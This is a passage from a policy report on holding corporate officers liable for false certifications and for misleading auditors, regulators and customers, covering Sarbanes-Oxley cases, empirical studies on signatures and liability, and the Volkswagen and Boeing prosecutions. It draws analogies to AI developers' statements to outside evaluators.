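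| Offence | Maximum fine | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying while knowing that the report does not meet the requirements | $1 million | 10 years |
| Wilfully certifying while knowing that the report does not meet the requirements | $5 million | 20 years |

Both offences require prosecutors to prove that the officer knew the report fell short; recklessness is not enough. The word "willfully" doubles the maximum sentence, but Congress did not define it. If it has its usual meaning in false-statement statutes, prosecutors would also have to prove that the officer knew signing was unlawful. The difference between the two offences would then be narrow, because few chief executives who knowingly certify a false report could plausibly think it legal.

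The first chief executive to stand trial under section 906 was Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama. In August 2002, weeks after the Act became law, he certified the company's accounts. Prosecutors said HealthSouth had by then overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion over several years to meet Wall Street's expectations.

The evidence that Scrushy knew about the fraud looked strong. All five former HealthSouth finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution, and several said they had discussed the false figures with him. One of them, William Owens, had secretly recorded conversations with Scrushy for the FBI. Scrushy's lawyers replied that his subordinates had committed the fraud behind his back and were blaming him to get shorter sentences. They also argued that the recordings contained no admission.

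On 28 June 2005, after weeks of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. The verdict suggests that his signature added little to the prosecution's case. Nobody disputed that he had signed, so the main question was what he knew, as in an ordinary fraud trial, and much of the evidence on that point came from confessed fraudsters. However, an acquittal sets no legal precedent and does not mean that the jurors believed him.

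Scrushy lost a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower. In 2009, an Alabama judge sitting without a jury found that he had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay HealthSouth about $2.9 billion. Shareholders had brought the suit on the company's behalf.

Prosecutors have since won convictions under section 906. Justia's *United States v. Wilson* (2018) summarises the case of Jeffrey Wilson, who ran Imperial Petroleum, an Indiana company with a biodiesel subsidiary. A jury convicted him on 21 counts, including wrongful certification of annual and quarterly reports, lying to an accountant and lying to government investigators. The judge sentenced him to 120 months in prison and ordered him to pay about $16.5 million in restitution. The Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions. Because Wilson was also guilty of securities fraud on much the same facts, his case doesn't show that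 prosecutors could have imprisoned him for the certifications alone.

### Repaying money without personal fault

Section 304 applies when a company has to restate (correct and reissue) its accounts because misconduct led it to break a financial reporting requirement. The chief executive and finance chief must then repay the company any bonus, incentive pay or share awards they received in the 12 months after it first published the faulty accounts, plus any profit from selling the company's shares in that period.

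If a chief executive received a $3 million bonus and made $2 million from selling shares in those 12 months, she would owe $5 million. The section does not make clear whose misconduct counts. Officers who had done nothing wrong argued that only their own misconduct counted.

The SEC tested the point in 2009 by suing Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts chain CSK Auto. It did not accuse him of taking part in or knowing about the accounting fraud at his company, but it sought more than $4 million from him. A federal judge in Arizona refused to dismiss the case, and Jenkins settled in 2011 for $2.8 million.

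The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, settled the question there in SEC v. Jensen (2016). Peter Jensen was chief executive of Basin Water, a California company that made equipment for treating contaminated water, and Thomas Tekulve was its finance chief. Both had certified the company's reports. The SEC alleged that the reports included millions of dollars in revenue from sales that were not genuine, and that both executives knew it. They denied knowing this, and a trial judge sitting without a jury found for them on every claim.

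The Ninth Circuit set aside that judgment because the SEC had been entitled to a jury. It also decided two questions of law. First, it held that an officer violates Rule 13a-14, the SEC rule that implements section 302, by signing a false certification, not only by failing to provide one. The court reasoned that otherwise an officer could comply by signing anything. The SEC can therefore sue over the certification itself, in addition to any claim for fraud.

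On the other question, the judges held that "misconduct" in section 304 means misconduct by the company, so the SEC can recover pay from a chief executive or finance chief who was not personally to blame. Jensen and Tekulve could therefore have to repay money even if a jury believed that they had not lied, and the ruling did not establish that either man had.

Only the SEC can enforce section 304, and companies cannot agree to relieve officers of liability under it. In Cohen v. Viray (2010), the Second Circuit rejected a settlement in which a maker of body armour would have indemnified its former chief executive and finance chief against section 304 payments. The judges thought that indemnity would defeat the section's purpose by returning the money to the officers who owed it.

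Section 304 resembles the responsible-officer doctrine in food and drug law, since both depend on the post a person holds. But Section 304 is milder in that the officer gives up money she earned while the accounts were wrong, without being convicted of a crime.

### The rule against lying to auditors

The closest existing parallel to a rule against AI companies deceiving outside evaluators is SEC Rule 13b2-2, which prohibits directors and officers from misleading their company's financial auditor. Unlike section 10(b), it requires no connection with a securities transaction, and it applies to what an officer tells the auditor even if no investor ever hears of it.

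The rule dates from February 1979. Investigations in the 1970s had found that American companies were paying bribes abroad and disguising them in their books. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which requires companies to keep accurate records and adequate accounting controls. The SEC then wrote Rule 13b2-2 to support those duties. The original rule survives as the first part of today's version. In connection with an audit or an SEC filing, it prohibits an officer from making a materially false or misleading statement to an accountant, or from leaving out a material fact that the accountant needs to avoid being misled.

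That part of the rule does not mention any state of mind. It can apply even if the auditor did not believe the statement and no one lost money. In 1979 the SEC took the view that Congress had not written scienter into the relevant part of the statute.

Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, codified as *Improper influence on conduct of audits*, also forbids officers and people under their direction to "fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate, or mislead" an auditor for the purpose of making the company's financial statements materially misleading. The SEC sets the detailed rules and has sole power to enforce the section in civil cases, so neither the auditor nor an investor can sue under it.

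The SEC's draft rule, *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2002), repeated the statute's requirement that the person act "for the purpose of" making the accounts misleading. The final version, *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), took effect in June of that year and dropped the reference to purpose. An officer now breaks the rule if she "knew or should have known" that her action, if successful, could make the accounts materially misleading.

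The SEC also changed the order of the verbs. In the draft, "fraudulently" came first and could have applied to all four. The final rule reads "coerce, manipulate, mislead, or fraudulently influence", so "fraudulently" most naturally applies only to "influence".

Both changes lower the standard of fault. For example, a finance chief might ask a customer to tell the auditor in writing that it has no right to return the goods it bought, when an unread email in her inbox shows that it does. The draft would have required the SEC to prove that she meant to distort the accounts, but under the final rule the SEC can argue that a finance chief should have known the terms of the deal. Because the rule includes the words "if successful", she can break it even if the letter doesn't mislead the auditor.

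"Should have known" is a negligence standard, and it is open to legal challenge. Congress prohibited conduct done for a particular purpose, and the Supreme Court held in *Hochfelder* that an SEC rule cannot go beyond the statute that authorizes it. The SEC can reply that it has other rule-making powers under the 1934 Act. None of the four main cases here decided the issue.

The 2003 rule covers pressure on auditors as well as lies to them. The SEC's examples, as listed by the trade publication Compliance Week, include offering or paying bribes or other financial incentives, threatening to cancel the auditor's contract, and trying to remove an audit partner who objected to the company's accounting. Outside evaluators of AI systems can face similar pressure, since a developer can withhold access from a group whose findings it dislikes. The rule does not protect these evaluators because it covers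 only accountants who audit or review a company's financial statements.

### The letter that management signs

Most of the false statements in cases under Rule 13b2-2 appear in a management representation letter. AS 2805, a standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires the auditor to obtain such a letter in every audit, normally signed by the chief executive and the chief financial officer. Congress created the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to supervise auditors of public companies.

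In the letter, the officers accept responsibility for the accounts. They confirm that they have made all financial records available, that there are no unrecorded transactions, and that they have disclosed any fraud or suspected fraud they know of, including allegations from employees. They can limit some of these statements to matters above an agreed size, but not those about management fraud.

The auditor may treat the letter as evidence but must still test the accounts. If other evidence contradicts a representation, the auditor has to investigate and consider whether to trust management's other statements. If officers refuse to sign the letter, the auditor can't give the accounts a clean opinion.

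Because facts change, the letter must cover events up to the date of the auditor's report. The PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment* describes when an auditor should ask for an updated letter, such as when a former auditor agrees to let the company reuse an old report alongside newer accounts. An evaluator who tests an AI model months before release has the same problem, because what the developer said about the model may no longer be true by release.

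### A finance chief who knew of a specific problem

Rita McConville was finance chief of Akorn, an Illinois drug manufacturer, from 1997 until March 2001. Judge Williams (2006), in *Rita J. McConville v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission*, wrote that Akorn's billing system ran on two incompatible software packages and that the company could not reliably tell who owed it money. Its auditor, Deloitte, warned the board about these problems in February 2000. McConville helped draft the reply, which promised a complete clean-up by the end of August.

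The clean-up did not happen. Later that year, Akorn's records showed that its largest customer, Cardinal Health, owed it about $4 million, while Cardinal's records showed that Akorn owed Cardinal about $800,000. McConville went to a meeting to resolve the dispute but took only the larger unpaid invoices. Cardinal then paid $913,000 and considered the matter closed. Akorn did not, and in March 2001 its chief executive wrote to Cardinal that more than $5 million was still in dispute.

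McConville signed two representation letters to Deloitte. In the first, dated 23 February 2001, she stated that management thought its allowance for unpaid bills was adequate and that the accounts needed no adjustment. By the time she signed the second, on 17 April, the board had demoted her to corporate controller. In it, she stated that nothing had happened since the first letter that would materially affect the accounts. Akorn filed its annual report the same day, showing a profit of about $2.2 million, which it later corrected to a loss of $2.4 million.

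Part of the evidence of McConville's knowledge was her own admission that the work of resolving the Cardinal dispute was "far from complete" on the day she signed the second letter. The Seventh Circuit upheld the SEC's finding that she had lied to Deloitte in both letters and broken Rule 13b2-2. It also upheld the finding of securities fraud, applying the definition of recklessness from *Sundstrand*. She had known that the finance department was in disarray and that a dispute with the biggest customer remained open, but had still reassured the auditor.

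McConville argued that she could not be liable for the annual report because she had not signed or filed it. The judges rejected this because she had drafted and reviewed the core figures and assured the auditor that they were right. That part of the ruling is less secure since *Janus* (2011), which would give an officer in her position a better argument that she did not make the report's statements. *Janus* would not help her with the letters, because she signed them.

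An administrative judge had ordered McConville to give up nine months' salary, but the SEC's commissioners dropped that requirement and ordered only that she commit no further violations. The court reviewed whether substantial evidence supported the SEC's findings rather than deciding for itself what had happened. Her letters predated the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the original 1979 rule applied and the "should have known" test was not needed.

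### A finance chief whose knowledge nobody proved

Prabhat Goyal also signed representation letters that a jury could have found untrue, but the Ninth Circuit threw out all 15 of his convictions. He was finance chief of Network Associates, the antivirus company better known as McAfee, from about 1997 to 2001. Prosecutors charged him with securities fraud, making false filings and lying to the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and the jury convicted him in 2007, according to Courthouse News.

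The dispute was about when Network Associates should have counted revenue. At the end of most quarters, the company offered its largest distributor, Ingram Micro, discounts and other favours to buy large amounts of software. It counted the revenue when it shipped the software to Ingram. Prosecutors said that US accounting rules required it to wait until Ingram had resold it. They did not claim that the deals were illegal or that the revenue was imaginary.

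In *USA v. Prabhat Goyal*, Judge Clifton (2010) rejected the fraud and false-filing counts because prosecutors had not shown how much the timing of the disputed sales affected the company's results. They had shown that accounting for all the company's sales later would have changed its results materially, but they objected only to the sales to Ingram, and the jury had no figures for the effect of those sales alone.

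The counts of lying to the auditor rested on two statements in the letters. The first was that the company's accounts complied with the accounting rules. The prosecution's evidence was too weak on most of the alleged breaches, because no witness had calculated whether the company had set aside enough for future discounts and returns. The exception was that a subsidiary, NetTools, bought unsold software back from Ingram. Clifton accepted that a jury could find that this arrangement broke the rules and that Goyal's statement was therefore false.

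The second statement, repeated in seven letters, was that the company had told PwC about all sales terms. But the company had not given PwC the letters setting out the terms of its deals with Ingram. The defence argued that PwC could see the same terms in debit memos, the claims Ingram later submitted for its discounts. One auditor testified that a memo written in August was no use to someone deciding in June how to record a sale. Clifton called this a close question but thought a reasonable juror could side with the auditor.

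Prosecutors therefore had enough evidence of falsity on both statements, and Goyal's state of mind decided the case. They had to prove that he knew the statements were false and made them wilfully, which the court took to mean that his actions were voluntary and knowingly wrongful. Clifton went through their evidence and rejected each item:

- Goyal wanted the company to meet its revenue targets, and half of his bonus depended on corporate goals. Clifton replied that this was true of executives generally and showed only that he was doing his job.
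- He was a qualified finance chief who understood the accounting rules. That could not make him a criminal for every accounting mistake.
- Two colleagues said that they had noticed problems. Neither had noticed anything wrong with the NetTools arrangement, so their evidence could not show what he knew about it.
- He had said that he "couldn't know" about a memo enclosing some of the letters with Ingram's terms. Prosecutors saw this as deliberate ignorance, but nothing in the memo suggested a breach of the accounting rules.
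- A former controller had held the letters back from PwC because he believed that Goyal wanted him to. He admitted that Goyal had never told him so, and he had left the company before the period covered by the charges.

The trial judge had relied on another argument, that the representation letters gave Goyal a duty to disclose the missing documents and he had breached it. Clifton thought this reasoning would turn a crime of deliberate deception into one of strict liability. An officer who promises full disclosure and then leaves something out has made a false statement, but prosecutors still have to prove that he knew it was false.

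In a footnote, Clifton explained that criminal liability under Rule 13b2-2 requires knowledge because the 1934 Act limits criminal liability for breaches of its accounting provisions to people who act knowingly. It also reasoned that the SEC cannot create a broader crime by rule. A court that followed this reasoning would probably limit the "should have known" test of 2003 to civil cases.

McConville and Goyal held the same post and signed the same kind of letter, but McConville knew of a large, unresolved dispute that contradicted what she wrote. Goyal knew a great deal about the business in general, but prosecutors could not point to anything he had seen that showed him his letters were false. The burden of proof was also lower in McConville's case, so the evidence that satisfied the SEC might not have persuaded a criminal jury.

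Courts drew the same distinction in two civil cases that Clifton cited. In SEC v. Retail Pro (2009), a finance chief signed letters stating that he knew of no allegations of fraud, after the company's contract administrator had emailed him a credible one. The court held that he had violated Rule 13b2-2. In SEC v. Espuelas (2008), another court found no violation, because there were no warning signs that the statements to the auditors were misleading.

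A dispute like the one over Ingram's debit memos could easily arise with an AI evaluator. Suppose a developer says it has disclosed every incident it knows of, but one serious incident appears only in the thousands of pages of raw logs it gave the evaluator. An executive could honestly believe that handing over the logs counted as disclosure. To convict her of knowingly lying under a rule like 13b2-2, prosecutors would want more specific evidence, such as a message asking colleagues not to list the incident because the evaluator would never find it in the logs.

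Chief Judge Kozinski agreed with Clifton and rebuked the prosecutors, writing that they should not have brought the case without clear evidence of wrongdoing and that it had devastated Goyal's personal and professional life. Goyal's former employer had paid millions of dollars for his defence.

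## What studies found about signatures and personal exposure

Court cases show what happened to particular officers after a false statement came to light, but not how many others told the truth because they feared the same treatment. Researchers in economics, accounting and psychology have tried to find out. Some tested whether people become more careful or honest when they sign their name to something. Others tested whether officers behave differently when the law makes it easier or harder to sue them. The Sarbanes-Oxley certifications introduced a signature and new penalties together, so their separate effects are hard to measure.

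### How investors reacted to the first certificates

On 27 June 2002, shortly before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of about 950 companies with revenue above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. For 688 of these companies, the deadline was 14 August. In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, Hirtle (2006) treated the order as a natural experiment, a real event that researchers can study much like a planned trial.

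The usual method is an event study, which looks for abnormal returns. Researchers first work out how a company's shares normally move with the market. They then subtract the return they would expect on the day of the event from the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

β measures how strongly the shares follow the market, and α is their average return when the market is flat. If the shares rise 1.5% on a day when the formula predicts 0.5%, their abnormal return is 1%, or 100 basis points.

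*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, 2007) examined the 688 companies and found no significant abnormal return either when executives certified or when they failed to. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad". More than 95% of the companies met the deadline, and the rest were bankrupt or already known to have accounting problems. The finding about companies that failed to certify is weak evidence because it rests on fewer than 35 of them.

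Griffin and Lont, in *Taking the Oath* (2005), studied the same order and also found no abnormal returns, although share prices became more volatile around the certification dates. Chang and colleagues, in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006), found that the shares of companies certifying under the order rose on average. They argued that a sworn statement makes accounts more credible to investors, who know less about the company than its managers do.

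Hirtle thought that a certificate might matter more for banks, because outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of their loans or keep track of quickly changing investments. She studied 40 bank holding companies (companies that own banks), all of which certified. On the day a company certified, its shares rose on average only 20 to 30 basis points more than expected, which was not statistically significant.

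The first two banks certified on 31 July, and their shares gained 220 to 245 basis points. Shares of banks that had not yet certified also rose that day. Hirtle reasoned that investors expected the others to certify too, so she added each bank's abnormal return on 31 July to its return on its own certification day. The total averaged 85 to 100 basis points.

That estimate depends heavily on one day and on her explanation for it. Many banks also filed their quarterly reports on the day they certified, so investors could have been reacting to other news. Hirtle checked both problems and found that the 15 banks that filed and certified on different days had similar or larger gains, while the 25 next-largest banks, which the order did not cover, had no significant gain. Her explanation is plausible for those 40 banks, but they are a small group with unusually opaque businesses.

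None of these studies directly measured honesty. A price rise suggests that the certificates reassured investors, but investors can be wrongly reassured. Richard Scrushy, for example, certified HealthSouth's false accounts that same August. A flat price doesn't prove that certification failed. If the threat of an oath had made a finance chief correct a dubious figure in July, the price might not have moved on the day he signed. The order also covered the 2001 accounts, which most of the companies had already published, so it could do little to change how executives prepared them.

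### When audit partners had to give their names

Studies of auditors come closer to measuring conduct. In 2009 the PCAOB, which supervises US auditors, considered making engagement partners, the accountants in charge of each company's audit, sign audit reports in their own names as well as the firm's. It compared the idea to the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications and suggested that "the act of signing itself" could make partners feel more accountable. Accounting firms replied that partners already had reputations to protect, that signatures would expose them to lawsuits, and that nervous partners would raise costs by doing unnecessary checks.

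The UK had already adopted the stronger rule in its Companies Act, which requires engagement partners to sign audit reports personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared UK companies in the year before and the year after the change, using companies in the US and other European countries as controls.

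Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so researchers often estimate it from accruals, which are accounting entries for money earned or owed before cash changes hands. Managers can use accruals to move profit from one year to another. Discretionary accruals are the part that a statistical model can't explain from the company's business, and large ones may mean the auditor let managers adjust the figures too freely.

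Researchers often use a difference-in-differences design to separate a rule's effect from general trends. Suppose average discretionary accruals fall from 10% to 6% of assets at companies under a new rule, but from 10% to 8% at companies outside it. The rule's estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, or 2 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule.

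Carcello and Li estimated that discretionary accruals fell by 0.041 after the signature requirement began, based on 2,104 observations. Researchers normally express accruals as a share of a company's assets, so this is a fall of about 4 percentage points. Audit fees also rose. The study's main weakness is that the requirement began during the financial crisis, which affected countries and industries differently, so comparing one year with the next can't fully separate the effects of the requirement from those of the crisis.

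As a compromise, US regulators have required accounting firms since 31 January 2017 to name the engagement partner on a separate form on the PCAOB's website (PCAOB Rule 3211). The partner still signs the audit report in the firm's name. In *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) found that audit quality and fees both rose in the first year.

In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) tested whether the new rule had caused such changes, using between 2,203 and 3,226 US companies, depending on the measure. Chan Li had also worked on the UK study. They too found lower discretionary accruals when they compared only the first year under the rule with the year before. They then added two control groups: companies that had already identified their audit partner at shareholder meetings, and companies whose auditors had signed their reports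 shortly before the rule took effect.

Once they made these comparisons, eight of the nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect. The ninth showed that companies reported bad news sooner. Fees rose about 4% relative to companies that had already identified their partners, but not relative to the other control group.

Cunningham and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on discretionary accruals in the US. In one of the main comparisons, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.019 to 0.014. The UK estimate of −0.041 lies well outside that range, so they concluded that any US effect was probably much smaller than the UK one. They also noted that American partners already faced more lawsuits and closer supervision than British partners, which may have left less room for improvement.

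They had data for only the first year. Ideally they would have counted accounts that later proved wrong, but an average of 786 days passed in their data between the start of a misstated period and the announcement that a company would correct it. They therefore had to rely on signs that misstatements were likely. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early studies also found no significant market reactions when the partners' names appeared on the PCAOB's website.

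Evidence from the Netherlands makes it less likely that a personal signature improves audits while a name on a form does not. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay and colleagues, 2014) compared Dutch audits after partners had to sign with earlier Dutch audits and with audits in the UK, which did not have the same rule at the time. It found no substantial change on several measures. The British improvement may have had other causes, or signatures may help only in some legal systems.

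### The claim about signing at the top

Psychologists once appeared to have found that people lie less if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman (2012) reported this result and argued that signing first made people think about ethics before they had a chance to lie.

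The article described two laboratory experiments and one field experiment. In the first, 101 people solved number puzzles for money and reported their own scores. About 37% of those who signed at the top of the form overstated their scores, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In the field experiment, customers of a US car insurer reported their mileage on forms. They had a reason to report fewer miles, since their premiums could depend on it. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 10% more, which Shu and colleagues took as a sign of honesty.

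In 2020 the same five researchers, working with Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, reported six more experiments. Five tested the same idea on 4,559 people, and one closely repeated an original laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. Signing at the top made no difference in any of them. The larger samples make this much better evidence than the original experiments.

The field data then turned out to be fake. In August 2021, the research blog Data Colada showed that the reported distances were spread almost evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles and stopped abruptly there, whereas most real drivers cover moderate distances and a few drive a great deal. The journal retracted the article the following month. The bloggers later reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments too.

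People in both groups signed, and the claim that failed to replicate was only about where on the page they did so. Participants in the laboratory experiments did not face prosecution or a lawsuit for lying, so neither the original result nor the replication is evidence about whether legal penalties deter executives. The replication does weaken the case for expecting an AI developer's head of safety to be more truthful merely because someone redesigned the form she signs.

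### When the law made officers safer to sue or safer from suit

A better test of exposure would compare officers whose liability had changed with similar officers whose liability had not. American state law makes some of these comparisons possible. Officers owe their company a duty of care, which means making decisions carefully, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests before their own. These duties depend on the state where the company chose to incorporate, even if it does business elsewhere.

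In 2001 Nevada greatly reduced the liability of officers and directors for breaching these duties. They would no longer be liable by default unless they committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law, according to *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021). The change applied to Nevada companies immediately, without a shareholder vote.

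*What Happens in Nevada?* (Barzuza and Smith, 2014) compared the accounts of companies from different states between 2000 and 2011. Nevada companies were 30–40% more likely than others to have to restate their accounts. The gap remained when the study counted only more serious cases, such as those that raised suspicions of fraud or led to official investigations.

Companies choose whether to incorporate in Nevada, so managers who already keep careless accounts may go there for the legal protection. In that case, the law would attract companies with bad reporting without making their reporting worse. Barzuza and Smith found signs of this, as companies that moved to Nevada seemed prone to restatements before the move, although few companies moved. Barzuza and Smith also found some evidence that the law itself made reporting worse. They used the location of a company's headquarters to predict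 whether it would incorporate in Nevada, on the theory that location affects the choice of state but not the quality of the accounts. The result was statistically significant in at least one version of the test. However, location may affect a company in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the basic difference in restatements.

Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, compared Nevada companies before and after the 2001 change of law with similar companies elsewhere. After the change, Nevada companies lost value and performed worse, and their chief executives' pay depended less on results. Restatements caused by error also increased, which is consistent with the law, since it removed much of the threat of damages for carelessness but kept it for fraud.

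In *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?* (2017), Ofer Eldar, then a law professor at Duke University, disputed Donelson and Yust's findings about value. He pointed out that their final sample contained only 132 companies. His more basic objection was that Nevada companies could already protect their managers through their charters (founding documents) before 2001. About two-thirds of the Nevada companies in his own sample had done this, so the new law could have changed little for them.

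Eldar then repeated part of the earlier analysis with 204 companies, including some that had moved into or out of Nevada, and found only a very small, statistically insignificant fall in value. In a separate event study of 106 companies, he found no drop in share prices when Nevada passed the law. He suggested that weaker duties might suit small companies, for which lawsuits and close supervision cost more than they are worth.

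His tests examined companies' value, so they don't show whether officers became more careless with the accounts. Investors might accept more errors in return for lower legal costs. Evaluators of AI systems and people whom a dangerous model might harm would care about the errors but wouldn't share in the savings.

We also can't learn much from Nevada about the fear of a fraud claim because, as Eldar notes, a state can't exempt managers from federal securities law. An officer of a Nevada company who lied to investors was still liable under Rule 10b-5. The companies in his data were also typically far smaller than a leading AI developer, with median assets of $16.8 million in Nevada and $212 million in Delaware.

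Less exposure could also change how much companies disclose. Joel Houston and colleagues found that companies published fewer earnings forecasts when they expected the risk of litigation to fall, and more when they expected it to rise. This is the opposite of the common fear that liability makes executives keep quiet. The researchers drew partly on Nevada's 2001 law, and a lawyer discussing the study on JD Supra questioned their belief that the law protected executives in all types of securities lawsuits. Earnings forecasts are also an unusual kind of disclosure, because a company may publish one to warn investors before bad news leads to a lawsuit.

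### Delaware's newer experiment

*What Are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy* (2026) reports that about 60% of US public companies are incorporated in Delaware. Since 1986 the state has let companies protect their directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and by 2020 more than 95% of its public companies had done so. In August 2022 Delaware extended the option to officers. Officers are not protected against claims of disloyalty or bad faith, or in derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf.

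Companies adopted the new protection more slowly than law firms expected. In *Sticky Charters?*, Frankenreiter and Talley (2026) used a language model to search company charters for it and checked samples of the results against human readings. In the first year, only a single-digit percentage of Delaware's public companies amended their charters to add it. After more than three years, only a small minority of eligible companies had it. Many companies that had gone public since the reform also left it out, although including it in a new charter would have taken little extra effort.

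*From Directors to Officers*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports more activity. It counts 325 Delaware public companies with officer-protection proposals between August 2022 and June 2023, when these proposals began to appear on annual meeting agendas. The two accounts may be compatible, because a proposal is not yet an amendment.

Frankenreiter and Talley also found little reaction in share prices. They suggest that the protection may not matter much in practice, or that managers are waiting to see how courts and shareholders respond. The first explanation is plausible because so many other claims remain possible. But they measured adoption and share prices, not whether protected officers became less careful. Any attempt to measure that will face the same problem as in Nevada, because companies choose whether to adopt the protection.

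Texas now lets companies opt in to a version of Nevada's protection, and Nevada has extended its own to controlling shareholders, according to *Nevada v. Delaware* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). These changes may let researchers make better comparisons in a few years.

### What the Act cost, and what else it changed

In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that research linking the improvement to the Act was weak. The Act's direct costs were substantial, especially for smaller companies, but declined over time. Research on whether the Act made companies avoid useful risks was inconclusive.

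The review can't settle whether the certifications made accounts more accurate after 2002, because the Act's other reforms, including the PCAOB and the rule against misleading auditors, arrived at about the same time and might explain any improvement. So might the Enron and WorldCom scandals, which had frightened directors and investors before anyone signed a certification under the Act.

The number of restatements is also an ambiguous measure, because it rises both when companies make more false statements and when auditors get better at finding them. A successful reform could therefore produce more restatements at first. Comparisons between states are ambiguous in the same way if companies in one state face closer scrutiny than companies in another.

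### Why safety claims are harder to check afterwards

Even with these problems, researchers can check financial misstatements later in ways that they could not check many AI safety claims. If a company reports a sale that never happened, the cash will be missing and the customer's records will contradict the company's. The discovery may take two years or more, but it usually produces a corrected figure that a court or a researcher can compare with the original.

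The statements in the hypothetical letter about which model was supplied and which incidents were disclosed are similar, because internal messages, a former employee or a comparison of models could later prove them false.

A claim that a model's risk is acceptably low is hard to check against later events. Suppose an officer tells an evaluator that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, when the true chance is 1 in 50. There is a 98% chance that the year will pass without a catastrophe and, if the risk stays the same, about an 82% chance that ten years will. An absence of catastrophes would therefore do little to expose the officer's error, let alone show whether she had lied.

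To repeat the restatement studies with AI developers, researchers would have to count narrower falsehoods, such as a substituted model or an incident missing from a list. They could count only falsehoods that someone had found, so a company that gave evaluators little access might appear more honest than one that gave them more.

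## Individuals pursued over technical and regulatory statements, 2014 to 2025

Some false claims about products and safety came to light, often after people had died, hackers had broken in or investors had lost money. Between 2014 and 2025, American prosecutors and regulators pursued individuals over such claims, among them a peanut processor, an emissions manager, a Boeing pilot and two heads of corporate security. Most of them had vouched for a laboratory result, a piece of software or a security practice, and had nothing to do with their company's accounts.

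### Certificates for untested peanuts

Stewart Parnell ran the Peanut Corporation of America, which made peanut paste and other ingredients for food manufacturers. Its customers expected each shipment to come with a certificate of analysis, a document summarising laboratory tests on the product. The company sent certificates reporting clean results for peanuts that nobody had tested, and sometimes for batches in which a laboratory had found salmonella. Investigators linked its products to an outbreak in 2008 and 2009 with more than 700 confirmed illnesses and nine deaths.

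Parnell's lawyers presented him as a poor manager who had left testing to his subordinates. That defence would have been weak under the responsible-officer doctrine, but prosecutors sought a fraud conviction, which could bring a longer sentence and required proof that he meant to deceive. Their evidence included his emails. When an employee warned him that a shipment was waiting for salmonella results, Parnell replied "just ship it" because he could not afford to lose another customer. Two former plant managers who had pleaded guilty also testified against him.

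In September 2014 a federal jury in Georgia convicted Parnell on 67 counts. The judge later sentenced him to 28 years in prison, compared with the three months the DeCosters received for unknowingly selling contaminated eggs. The jury also convicted the plant's quality manager, Mary Wilkerson, of obstructing the Food and Drug Administration's investigation, and she received five years.

### Describing software to a regulator

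Volkswagen and Boeing each needed government approval for a machine whose behaviour depended on software, and officials relied partly on each company's description of that software.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed high readings in 2014, and American regulators asked the company to explain them. Until early 2015, Oliver Schmidt ran the Michigan office that dealt with those regulators. In April 2014 he wrote to a colleague that the company first had to decide whether to be honest.

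Schmidt later admitted that by the summer of 2015 he knew about the software and had agreed to help hide it. That August he met a senior official at California's air regulator and gave him technical excuses for the readings, while Volkswagen was seeking approval for its 2016 models. Two weeks later another Volkswagen employee defied instructions and told the regulator about the software.

FBI agents arrested Volkswagen manager Oliver Schmidt at Miami airport in January 2017. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to violating the Clean Air Act. Before sentencing, he told the judge that he had followed a script approved by managers and a company lawyer. The judge still sentenced him to seven years in prison, the maximum for those charges, and fined him $400,000. Prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018. He denies wrongdoing and has never faced an American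 court because he lives in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

Mark Forkner, chief technical pilot for the Boeing 737 MAX, dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need for a new aircraft. The MAX's MCAS system could push the nose down automatically. The company had told the group that MCAS would operate only in rare manoeuvres at high speed, but Boeing's engineers then extended it to low speeds. In November 2016 Forkner saw MCAS operate at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

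Two months later he emailed the FAA asking it to leave MCAS out of its training report, saying the system operated far outside normal flying conditions. The FAA agreed to leave it out. MCAS later contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

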